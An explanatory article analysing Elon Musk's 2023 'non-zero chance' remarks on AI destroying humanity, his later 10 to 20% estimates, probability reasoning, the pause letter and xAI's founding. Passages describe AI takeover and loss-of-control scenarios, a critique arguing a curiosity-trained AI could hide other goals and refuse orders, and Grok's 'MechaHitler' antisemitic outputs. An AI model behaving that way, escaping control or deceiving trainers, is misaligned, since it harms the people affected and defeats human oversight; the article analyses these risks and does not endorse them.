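# Elon Musk's May 2023 remarks on a "non-zero chance" of AI "going Terminator"

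## The transcripts: what Musk said on CNBC and a week later

In May 2023 Elon Musk told two interviewers that the chance of artificial intelligence (AI) destroying humanity was "not zero". He spoke to David Faber of the American business channel CNBC on 16 May and to Thorold Barker of the Wall Street Journal on 23 May. According to accounts of the second interview, Musk spoke of a "non-zero chance" of AI "going Terminator", a reference to the 1984 film in which a military AI turns on the people who built it.

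Musk ran the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and, since October 2022, Twitter. He had co-founded OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015 and, according to Fortune (2023), left after a power struggle with Sam Altman, its chief executive. By 2023 he was complaining in public that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-seeking company. On CNBC he compared this to funding a group to save the Amazon rainforest and watching it become a lumber company. He told Faber he had given OpenAI about $50 million; *Elon Musk weighs in on a Google and Microsoft search rival* (Prakash, 2023) puts the gift at $100 million. He had also just founded a competitor, then called X.AI.

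Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of that work. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term started on internet forums and spread widely in 2023. People who quote a P(doom) often don't say what they count as doom, what period the estimate covers, or whether they are assuming that someone builds AGI, and Musk didn't specify any of these in his remarks.

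### The CNBC interview, 16 May 2023

Faber interviewed Musk at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, just after the company's annual shareholder meeting. Most of the unofficial transcript that CNBC (2023) released is about car prices, Twitter and working from home. AI comes up near the end. Faber mentioned the productivity gains that people expected from it, noted that Musk had long been worried, and asked, "what percentage do you give the chance that it will destroy humanity?"

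That question called for a number, and Musk didn't give one. He began by saying that people call the arrival of AGI a singularity because what comes after is so hard to predict. The term comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which the equations stop giving usable answers. If nobody can predict what follows AGI, then any odds would be baseless, which is a reason to refuse the question.

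He still described the odds in words. He called AI "a double-edged sword", with "a strong probability" of making life much better and bringing an age of abundance, but also "some chance that it goes wrong and destroys humanity". He then said the line that people remember, "Hopefully that chance is small, but it's not zero", and concluded that people should take whatever actions they can think of to make the bad outcome less likely. The Hill quoted the answer in the same words.

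Faber did not press Musk for the missing percentage and moved on to the pause letter, which Musk had signed. This open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. The word "Terminator" does not occur in the transcript. Musk had mentioned the film on CNBC in 2014, according to Shen (2017).

An earlier exchange in the interview helps in reading the answer because it shows how Musk treats hedges. When Faber reminded him that he had promised fully self-driving cars before, Musk objected that he had never said Tesla would get there: "I said, I think." So he regards the qualifier as part of the claim and expects to be held only to the qualified version.

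The other moment came when Musk told Faber that Joe Biden had won in 2020, but that with 100 million votes there would always be an amount of fraud "that is not zero". He immediately added that the fraud was too small to change the outcome. The comparison is inexact, because he was describing an amount here and a probability later. Still, minutes before he used the phrase about the end of humanity, he had used it for something he thought was real but didn't matter much.

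### The Wall Street Journal event, 23 May 2023

A week later Musk spoke to Barker, the Journal's editor for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, at the paper's CEO Council Summit. PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Third Horse’ in Google-Microsoft AI Race* places the summit in London. No full transcript like CNBC's has surfaced, so the passage must be pieced together from several outlets' reports.

Fox Business' *Elon Musk raises concerns over advanced AI* describes the setting most fully. When asked which AI scenario he lost sleep over, Musk said he didn't expect AI to set out to kill everyone, "but it might put us under strict controls." Business Insider reports that by controls he meant an AI that takes charge for "the safety of all the humans" and becomes a sort of "uber-nanny". Both outlets also report that he warned of "a risk that advanced AI either eliminates or constrains humanity's growth"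 and compared the technology to a genie, which is dangerous because it can grant any wish.

The Terminator line appears in three versions. Prakash quotes it as "There's a non-zero chance of it going Terminator." Fox Business reports a non-zero chance of AI "going full 'Terminator'". *Musk Issues New Stark Warning on How AI Could Impact Humanity* (2023), from NewsBusters, a partisan site that monitors the press, has "there's a small chance of it going Terminator". The Wall Street Journal made a podcast episode from the interview, *Elon Musk Opens Up About His Hopes and Challenges for Twitter* (2023), but the episode's description covers only Twitter, advertisers and presidential candidates, so it does not settle the wording.

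Musk probably said "non-zero" rather than "small", a difference that matters because only "small" makes a claim about how large the chance is. Two of the three outlets have "non-zero", and the NewsBusters version seems to blend it with his next sentence, which Prakash and Business Insider quote identically: "It's a small likelihood of annihilating humanity, but it's not zero." That sentence contains his main point, and nobody disputes its wording.

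Fox Business and NewsBusters both report Musk saying that "artificial generative intelligence", almost certainly a garbled form of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), was three to six years away. That would put its arrival between 2026 and 2029, but he gave no date for when AI might annihilate humanity.

### What the words commit him to

On CNBC, Musk expressed hope that the chance was small, whereas at the Journal event he said that it was. Read strictly, he became more reassuring within a week. This difference doesn't support much of a conclusion, because both remarks were off the cuff and people don't choose their adverbs that carefully on stage. But it is inaccurate to cite the CNBC answer as Musk saying the risk is small.

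In the second interview, at the Journal event, Musk attached the "small likelihood" to AI *annihilating* humanity. The uber-nanny is a separate outcome, which he considered likelier if the NewsBusters summary is right. But a permanent AI guardian that people can't dismiss is a loss of control from which humanity never recovers, which counts as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition. His remarks are therefore compatible with a high P(doom), even if he believes extinction is very unlikely.

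"Not zero" excludes only a probability of exactly zero. It is true of a one-in-a-million chance and of a 40% chance, so it contradicts only someone who is certain that AI is safe.

And there is a well-known argument that nobody should be certain of that. The statistician Dennis Lindley called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. It follows from Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a belief in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

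P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(H), the starting belief, is zero, then the right-hand side is zero too, so no evidence can move someone who starts at zero on "AI will destroy humanity." Someone who starts at one in a million would move to about one in a thousand after seeing evidence a thousand times more likely if AI is dangerous than if it is safe. Zero therefore belongs only to things that are actually impossible. Saying "not zero" commits a speaker to very little, and a careful optimist has to agree with it. Google DeepMind's chief AI officer took roughly this position in August 2026, according to the headline of Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026), which has the executive calling the odds "not zero" and disagreeing with Musk's prediction.

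In everyday speech, someone who says the chance of rain is "not zero" usually means that it is low but you might take a coat. A good deal of research has examined how people interpret such phrases, and the results are discouraging.

The classic case comes from Sherman Kent, who ran the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) office that wrote its formal estimates. In 1951 his office judged a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year to be "a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

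In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed giving each phrase a number and a margin. "Probable" was 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" was 7%, give or take about 5. "Possible" covered everything between impossibility and certainty, and he wanted analysts to use it only when they could not put odds on something. "Not zero" belongs with "possible" because it gives no estimate of the odds.

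If Musk's "strong probability" of a good outcome in the CNBC answer corresponds to Kent's "probable", it means 63% to 87%. The remaining 13% to 37% covers every other outcome, including destruction, the uber-nanny and futures in which AI is mildly disappointing. On that reading, the answer puts the chance of destruction well below even odds but sets no lower limit except zero.

When Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed about 1,700 people for the *Harvard Business Review* in 2018, readings of "a real possibility" ran from roughly 20% to 80%, the same spread Kent had found in his office. David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2009 that readers of climate reports interpret verbal probabilities as closer to 50% than intended. For example, they take "very unlikely", which the reports define as under 10%, to mean something higher. Adam Harris and Adam Corner showed in 2011 that people attach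 a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is worse. A listener who hears of a "small likelihood" of annihilation will therefore probably infer a higher probability than if the same words described a train delay.

Musk's later usage is the best clue to what he means, and it also suggests a higher probability. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports that in October 2024 Musk put the chance of AI going bad at "10% to 20%" and in the next sentence said that the chances "aren't zero". So he can use the phrase for a chance as high as one in five. He said this 17 months after the interviews, so it doesn't prove that he had the same figure in mind in May 2023, but it rules out the reading that he uses "not zero" only to mean "negligible".

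### Why a tiny chance might matter anyway

Musk ended his CNBC answer by inferring that because the chance isn't zero, people should do whatever they can think of to reduce it. That inference relies on an expected-loss argument, which he didn't state.

Expected loss is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. Take the most relaxed reading of "not zero", one in a million, and a world of 8 billion people:

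0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk, saving 4,000 lives in expectation. If a government is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death, a little less than American transport regulators allow, the measure is worth up to $40 billion. At a 1% risk, the same calculation gives 80 million expected deaths, and halving the risk is worth $400 trillion, several times what the whole world produces in a year. These figures exclude people who have not been born yet, and philosophers who include them get far larger totals.

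So a person can think that AI will almost certainly be fine and still want to spend heavily on making sure, just as people buy fire insurance for houses they don't expect to burn down.

The argument is too strong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom showed why in a 2009 story called *Pascal's Mugging*. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe it, but the stranger replies that the chance surely isn't zero. However small a chance Pascal names, the stranger can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous stakes is vulnerable to the same reasoning, and can end up paying for protection against almost anything a clever person can describe.

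The "non-zero chance" argument can also be made against slowing AI down. Musk said in the same answer that AI would probably bring an age of abundance. If so, slowing it down would delay medicines, and people would die waiting for them. A superintelligence also has a non-zero chance of saving humanity from some other catastrophe, such as an engineered plague. If every option has a non-zero chance of dooming everyone, people can't choose between them without knowing how big the chances are and how much a given action would change them.

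One old way to avoid this problem is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested one in ten thousand, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, because such men don't worry about it. Any threshold is arbitrary, and ignoring many small risks one by one can mean ignoring a large combined risk. Still, the idea shows why the number Faber asked for matters. If the risk is one in a million, Musk's case for action depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, as in Pascal's mugging. If it is 10%, ordinary caution is enough to make the case, since nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing.

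## Musk's stated odds of an AI catastrophe, 2014 to 2026

In March 2024, ten months after Faber asked him for a percentage, Musk gave one at the Abundance Summit, an annual event for entrepreneurs and investors. He said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that it was "about 10% or 20%". He has used that range, or one end of it, several times since, but has also gone back to "not zero" when an interviewer pressed him on it.

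| Date | Venue | What he said | Outcome named | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | CNBC | "potentially a dangerous outcome" | Something like *The Terminator* | None |
| April 2023 | Twitter post | Anyone who puts the risk at 0% is an idiot | Not defined | None |
| May 2023 | CNBC; Wall Street Journal event | "not zero"; "a small likelihood" | Destroying or annihilating humanity | None |
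| September 2023 | US Senate forum on AI | Above zero (repeated in November) | AI killing everyone | None |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | "about 10% or 20%" | The end of humanity | None |
| October 2024 | Investment summit, Riyadh | "10% to 20%" | AI "goes bad" | None |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | "only a 20% chance" | "annihilation" | None |
| March 2025 | Ted Cruz's podcast | "20% likely. Maybe 10%" | Killer robots annihilating humanity (Cruz's words) | 5 to 10 years |
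| May 2025 | CNBC | "some chance" | "a bad outcome" | None |
| July 2025 | Launch of xAI's Grok 4 | AI will most likely be good | Not defined | None |
| July 2026 | The Economist | "It's not zero" | Killer robots wiping out humanity (the interviewer's words) | 10 years (the interviewer's) |
| September 2026 | China Media Group | 10% | People "being replaced" | About 10 years, from the question |
| October 2026 | Walter Isaacson's podcast | The threat still exists | A threat to human survival | None |

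The CNBC, Cruz and Economist entries rest on transcripts, the last two on Chinese translations, and most of the others on press reports.

### From "Terminator" to a percentage

Musk gave no odds of an AI catastrophe in the 2014 interview. CNBC's Julia Boorstin asked him why he had put money into Vicarious, a small AI company, when he made almost no outside investments. He said he wasn't really after a return but liked to keep an eye on what was going on in AI. He had also backed the AI laboratory DeepMind before Google bought it. Boorstin's colleague Kelly Evans asked what the danger was, and he said there had been movies about this, "like Terminator". When she asked what anyone could do about it, he said he didn't know.

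In May 2023, Musk's only argument for a "non-zero chance" of AI "going Terminator" was that the people who built the AI in the film didn't expect it to turn on them either. That argument supports caution but doesn't give a probability. He offered little more until 2024, though at the Senate forum he said he thought the chance was low.

Even after Musk put a number on the risk, he was tentative about it. In Riyadh, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, he said AI was "most likely going to be great" and that the chance of it going bad "could be" 10% to 20%.

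Musk's answer to Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, is the most specific in the series, but the transcripts differ. Cruz asked how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. In the Singju Post (2025) version, Musk replies "Likely, maybe 10%" and then, on the time frame, "Actually 10 years". Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’ and Said Elon Musk Told Him* (2026) has "20% likely. Maybe 10%", within five to 10 years. The second version is almost certainly right, because "Likely, maybe 10%" would be a strange answer and Musk immediately called the glass 80 to 90% full, which leaves 10 to 20%.

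This is the only time in the series that Musk himself put a deadline on annihilation. With a deadline, his answer converts into an annual risk, if the danger is the same every year:

10% over ten years: 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year

20% over five years: 1 − 0.8^(1/5) ≈ 4.4% a year

Musk's answer took a few seconds, and the highest odds of catastrophe he gave were four times the lowest.

Faber raised the subject again on 20 May 2025, in the second of two interviews with Musk that day. Musk Wiki's *CNBC / David Faber (2025, secondary)* quotes CNBC's transcript of that conversation. Faber observed that Musk mentioned the "20% chance of annihilation" less often than he used to. Musk didn't repeat or withdraw the figure. He said people should always consider that there is "some chance of a bad outcome", and asked whether we are living in a movie by Gene Roddenberry, who created *Star Trek*, or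 James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*. Two months later, according to Fortune (2025), he said at the Grok 4 launch that AI would most likely be good, and that he'd like to be around to see it even if it wasn't.

### The Economist interview, July 2026

Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, gave Musk two clear chances to restate or revise his number. He took neither.

She first reminded him that he had told Cruz there was a 10 to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity, said he now seemed very relaxed, and asked whether he had changed his view. In the machine transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he answered that there was still risk and "It's not zero", but that he had decided to look on the bright side. He said he couldn't see any way to stop AI and robots, and that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't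 press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone.

About a minute later, she asked again whether he still put the odds at 10 to 20%. Musk replied that in the long run we're all dead, and talked about the heat death of the universe, the very distant future in which everything has cooled and spread thin. He said that if the destination is terrible, it's all about the journey.

Minton Beddoes, not Musk, gave the figure in this exchange, but several accounts missed this. Fong's *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI* attributes the 10 to 20% to Musk as "a stark assessment". The summary attached to another transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), says he "maintained" it, although the transcript itself identifies the speakers.

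If Musk's estimate had fallen from 20% to 1%, he would have had every reason to say so when asked twice, so he probably still puts the odds near 20%. But that is an inference from his dodging the question, and it shouldn't count as a new estimate.

Musk was much more forthcoming about control. When Minton Beddoes asked whether humans would still be in charge in ten years, he said he thought it unlikely, comparing it to chimpanzees being in charge of humans. If that loss of control is permanent, his answer, taken at face value, implies a P(doom) over 50%, and his 10 to 20% estimate covers only the scenario in which everybody dies.

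Musk expects a curious AI that cares about truth to look after people, so he doesn't see his forecast as doom. When Minton Beddoes recalled that about ten years earlier he had feared humans would end up as pet Labradors at best, Musk said, "Labradors are pretty happy creatures." His forecast hasn't changed, but he now minds it less. He said something similar to his biographer Walter Isaacson in October. In the Chinese rendering, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he says he has never denied that the threat to human survival exists, and the editors' summary compares people under superintelligence to chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

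### Would he board the rocket?

Minton Beddoes then asked Musk whether, if the odds were 10 to 20% over ten years, he would get into one of his own rockets with the same chance of it blowing up and killing him. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he said, adding that the only thing to do was minimise the probability of the bad outcome.

赵, in *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview"), turned this into a plain yes and left out the words about not being able to do anything. In the headline, Musk is happy to board and enjoy the trip. But Musk changed the question: she had asked whether he would board, and he answered as if he were already in the air. He may have meant what the headline says, but people often say "yes, but" to acknowledge a question they are about to change.

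A 10 to 20% chance of catastrophe is about 27 to 54 times the risk NASA allows for astronauts flying to the space station. NASA requires the capsules that carry them, including SpaceX's, to keep the chance of killing the crew below about 1 in 270. Some people would still fly at the higher risk, and many probably would for the first trip to Mars.

The comparison fails because those people would be volunteers. A passenger can weigh the odds and stay at home, and a rocket explosion doesn't kill the people who stayed behind. Nobody has asked the other eight billion people whether they accept a 10 to 20% chance of dying so that they or their children might enjoy an age of abundance, and Musk's willingness to board doesn't show that they would. Their answers would differ. A man of 80 with a failing heart might accept the risk for a chance at new medicine, while his granddaughter might not.

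Governments often impose risks on people without asking each of them, such as factory pollution and dam failures, but they limit those risks strictly, and more strictly where people had no say. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as about the most a worker should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most an industry should impose on the public. The low end of the odds Musk gave Cruz, about 1% a year, is a hundred times the public limit.

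If Musk is right that nobody can stop AI development, it makes no sense to ask for people's consent to it. But he needs to show that, and his own remarks are evidence against it. He told Cruz that the race between America and China would depend on who controls the factories that make AI chips. Stopping development would still be hard, maybe very hard, but there are few of these factories, and governments at least know where they are. And by September he was supporting a call for AI companies to slow down, which would be pointless if they couldn't.

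### Two reports from September 2026

The range was in the news again that month without a new statement from Musk. On 9 September, Cruz told the hosts of the talk show *The View* that Musk had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. As Creepy Catalog points out, Cruz was recalling the March 2025 podcast, so the figure is not a new estimate. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) incorrectly dates their conversation to January.

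The interview with China Media Group, the state broadcaster, is new but hard to interpret. In the Chinese text from 央视财经 (2026), the broadcaster's finance channel, the interviewer asks what life will be like in ten years, with a billion humanoid robots, and how ordinary people should adapt. Musk says he will concentrate on the optimistic outlook, which he puts at 90%, but that people can't ignore the 10% risk of "being replaced". The Chinese verb, 被替代, could equally describe machines displacing humans as a species or a worker losing a job to a robot, and the conversation was about robots doing people's work.

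Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026) reports the 10% as the chance of a negative scenario, which is safer than calling it the chance of extinction. The figure does not establish that Musk had lowered his estimate from 10–20%, because he may not have been estimating the same thing.

### Where the 10 to 20% came from

Musk's stated estimate jumped between May 2023, when he called annihilation a "small likelihood", and the following March, when he put the chance as high as one in five. If he changed his mind, he never said why. The timing is also a bit odd, because GPT-4, the model that prompted the pause letter, came out two months before the CNBC interview. His estimate has barely moved since that March, in a period when he told 央视财经 he could see one breakthrough before going to sleep, another when he woke up and a third by lunchtime. News on that scale should usually change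 an estimate. The good and bad news may have cancelled out exactly, but it seems more likely that he wasn't updating his estimate.

Perhaps he was answering different questions. "Goes bad" is broader than "annihilation", and that could explain a higher number in Riyadh than at the Wall Street Journal event. But it can't explain why the number was then the same for everything. An outcome can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so:

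P(annihilation within ten years) ≤ P(annihilation ever) ≤ P(AI goes bad)

Musk has put each of these three outcomes at 10 to 20%, or at 20%. The probabilities can be equal only if almost every bad AI outcome is annihilation within a decade. In May 2023 he described an "uber-nanny" AI, a bad outcome in which everyone survives, so he doesn't believe that.

Musk seems to use an 80/20 split to mean mostly one thing, with a serious amount of the other. In the Cruz interview, before they got to AI, he was talking about government spending and put the mix at "80% waste, 20% fraud". A little later he described the problem as "80% incompetence and 20% malice". He then said the future of humanity was 80% likely to be wonderful.

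Musk probably borrowed the number from Hinton, whom he credited when he first used it but not in the later quotations. It also fit a feeling he already had. On Rogan's podcast he said "*only* a 20% chance", which suggests that he considers one in five small. If so, "small" in 2023 and "20%" in 2025 might describe the same belief rather than a rise in his estimate.

In none of these statements does he show a calculation. That is normal for a podcast, but people have done the work elsewhere. In a 2021 report the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the question into six steps, among them whether AI capable of planning and acting on its own will be feasible by 2070, whether it will be harder to build it safely than unsafely, and whether its attempts to gain power would end up disempowering everyone. He gave each step a probability, conditional on the ones before it:

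0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His inputs are guesses, but a critic can change one from 0.40 to 0.10 and recalculate the result. Critics can't test Musk's figure this way because it has no inputs to change.

### Forecasts with a due date

Musk's estimate can't be tested in time to be useful. After a catastrophe, nobody would be assessing forecasts, and if humanity is fine in 2035, that outcome will barely distinguish his estimate from a much lower one. Someone who had put the risk at 1% would have given that outcome a 99% chance, while Musk, at the 20% top of his range, would have given it 80%. The evidence would therefore favour the lower estimate by only 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24 to 1.

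Musk has also made many forecasts that can be checked by a set date. Two of them, from the May 2023 interview with Faber, were about Tesla's self-driving cars, which he knows far better than he knows the risk of an AI catastrophe. He said it looked as though Tesla would achieve full self-driving that year, and that it would have a "ChatGPT moment" no later than 2024, when millions of its cars would suddenly be able to drive themselves.

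The first was wrong. Tesla's owners still had to watch the road at the end of 2023, and that December the company recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the warnings that keep drivers paying attention. The second was wrong too, at least as he described it. Software Tesla released in early 2024 replaced most of the hand-written driving code with a neural network and drove noticeably better, which a generous judge could count in his favor, but in March of that year Tesla renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Its first robotaxi rides, in Austin in June 2025, had an employee in the front seat, and rides without one began in January 2026. Dutch regulators approved the supervised version for private owners in 2026.

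On the Cruz podcast, Musk also said he was "reasonably confident" that his federal cost-cutting team would produce net savings of a trillion dollars in the fiscal year starting in October 2025, provided nobody got in its way. He left at the end of May 2025, and that autumn the team put its savings at about $214 billion, a figure outside analysts considered inflated. The proviso lets him say the forecast wasn't wrong, as "I think" did with the cars.

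These misses don't show that his AI odds are worthless too. In each case, Musk expected his own organisations to deliver sooner, or deliver more, than they did. The predictions were sales pitches and rallying cries as much as forecasts, and he had a say in the result. If the habit carries over to AI at all, it should affect his dates, such as his July 2026 guess that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Moving that date back would make the danger later but no smaller. One could argue that a man so prone to optimism who still says 20% must privately fear something worse, but missed robotaxi deadlines are weak evidence for that.

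The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, an article based on the July interview, argues from a better reason that his predictions are worth taking seriously, "Believe them or not": he is doing more than any other entrepreneur to shape the future. That would be a reason to find out what he believes even if all his forecasts had failed.

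## Musk's conduct: the pause letter, xAI and what followed

Musk's actions might be better evidence of what he believes than an answer on a podcast, because he usually has more at stake when he acts. In the spring of 2023 he signed a letter asking AI labs to pause, and he also founded an AI lab. These two actions seem to contradict each other.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
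| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| 29 March | The press reports the letter and names Musk as a signatory |
| Mid-April | The Financial Times reports that he is planning a rival to OpenAI |
| 17 April | Fox News airs an interview in which he announces "TruthGPT" |
| 16 and 23 May | The CNBC and Wall Street Journal interviews |
| 12 July | xAI launches publicly |
| 14 July | Musk explains its aims in a live discussion on Twitter |

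SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business portal, shows that X.AI existed as a for-profit corporation 13 days before the date on the pause letter. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) names Musk as its director and Jared Birchall, his longtime adviser, as its secretary. Prakash dates the launch to April, but that is when the press found out about the company. Business Insider reported the same month that Musk had bought about 10,000 graphics processors for AI work at Twitter. So Musk was already preparing, without the public's knowledge, to compete with the labs he was asking to pause.

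### The pause letter

The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded it, and Musk gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though other AI research could continue. The pause was to cover every key developer and be verifiable by outsiders, and governments were to impose one if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, with independent audits, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

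Musk did not write the pause letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff drafted the text after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, and the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The total eventually reached 31,810. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

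When CNBC's Faber brought up the letter, Musk said that his friend Tegmark had wanted him to sign it and that he "knew it would be futile". He said he had signed so that he could say, "for the record, I have recommended that we pause." He gave the same explanation a month later at the VivaTech conference in France, as Mollman (2023) reports in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*.

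Musk was right that the call for a pause would fail. No leading lab announced a pause and no government imposed one. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a model meant to compete with GPT-4. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't present this as agreeing to the letter. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because the research would then happen in China. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called pausing a collective action problem, meaning that each lab might pause if all the others did, but none wanted to stop alone.

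If Musk expected the pause letter to fail, he gave up almost nothing by signing it, so his signature is weak evidence of how strongly he believed in the danger. It is also weak evidence of a scheme to hold back OpenAI, which would have worked only if the pause happened. But when he told Faber that he had foreseen the failure, the letter was already seven weeks old and plainly failing, and it is easy to misremember having known all along.

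The letter's terms suited Musk. xAI had no model close to GPT-4, so it could have worked through the six-month pause without breaking them. Its chatbot, Grok, came out in November 2023 and was weaker than GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. Musk's critics sometimes imply that founding xAI violated the letter, but it didn't. A pause would, however, have stopped OpenAI from training a more powerful model while xAI caught up.

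### Why he started another lab

Musk's explanation begins with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He told Faber that he used to stay at Page's house, where they talked about AI late into the evening, and that Page was "quite cavalier" about the danger. Google had bought DeepMind by then and, by Musk's estimate, employed three-quarters of the world's AI talent. The final straw, he said, was Page calling him a "specist" for favouring human consciousness over machine consciousness. Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes Page making the accusation, so the story predates the public quarrel between Musk and OpenAI's leaders.

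OpenAI was supposed to be Google's opposite, a nonprofit that shared its code, but by 2023 Musk thought it had become another Google. He told Faber that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had rights to all of the company's software and to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and could cut OpenAI off "at any point". He worried about who would really be in control if OpenAI built a superintelligence.

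Musk seems to have objected less to profit in AI than to who would be in charge. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised a nonprofit couldn't raise enough money and were discussing a for-profit structure. Musk, who had given at least $38 million, wanted to be chief executive with majority control. He left in 2018 after losing the struggle for control, although OpenAI publicly attributed his departure at the time to a potential conflict with Tesla's AI work. When he warned Faber that the profit motive could be dangerous in AI, X.AI had been registered as a for-profit for two months. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had also been a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good, but had given up that status by May 2024.

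Musk proposed competition as the remedy. At the Journal event he said the race needed "a significant third horse" alongside Google DeepMind and the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership, and that X.AI might work with Twitter and Tesla in a similar way. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) covered the launch on 12 July. Two days later Musk called xAI "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, and one of his engineers, Kyle Kosic, said the biggest danger of AI was a monopoly by a couple of entities. Most of the 12 founding staff, including Musk, had worked at Google or DeepMind, according to *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023).

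In the same discussion, Musk said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He also said he had been "somewhat reluctant" to enter the field.

### The truth-seeking plan

Musk also claimed that xAI's product would be safer. When he announced TruthGPT, he said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe", as quoted in Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI* (2023). By July he was calling for a "maximally curious" AI. He preferred this to programming in a morality because someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and because he feared that an AI taught what is good could switch to doing the opposite.

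*Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that being interesting to an AI would be poor protection for humans. It notes that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies." A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might finish studying people and move on to something else. Or it might study simulations of people instead, because they took fewer resources than real ones.

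Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to build such an AI. Developers reward a model for behaviour that looks curious, but many goals produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that is curious only about things that already exist would pass every test, and might later forbid people to have children because children would complicate what it studies. He thinks an AI that follows orders is a safer start. If its owner tells it to be curious and it begins dissecting people, the owner can tell it to stop, whereas an AI that values only curiosity has no reason to obey.

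In July 2025, after xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as it could back them up, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the episode as proof that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. The episode is decent evidence that xAI couldn't predict what one sentence of instructions would do. It is not evidence about whether a superintelligence that loved truth would spare us, since Grok was not such a system. Musk complained that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", which is roughly the opposite of what he set out to build.

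### Rules for everyone, and xAI's own

Musk supported AI regulation before he founded xAI. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'*, reports his claim that he used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to ask for it. Mollman dates a dinner between them to February 2015, before OpenAI existed. In 2023 Musk suggested a government "insights committee" to watch AI companies and propose rules, and told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that regulation would be annoying but "having a referee is a good thing", according to Seal (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'*.

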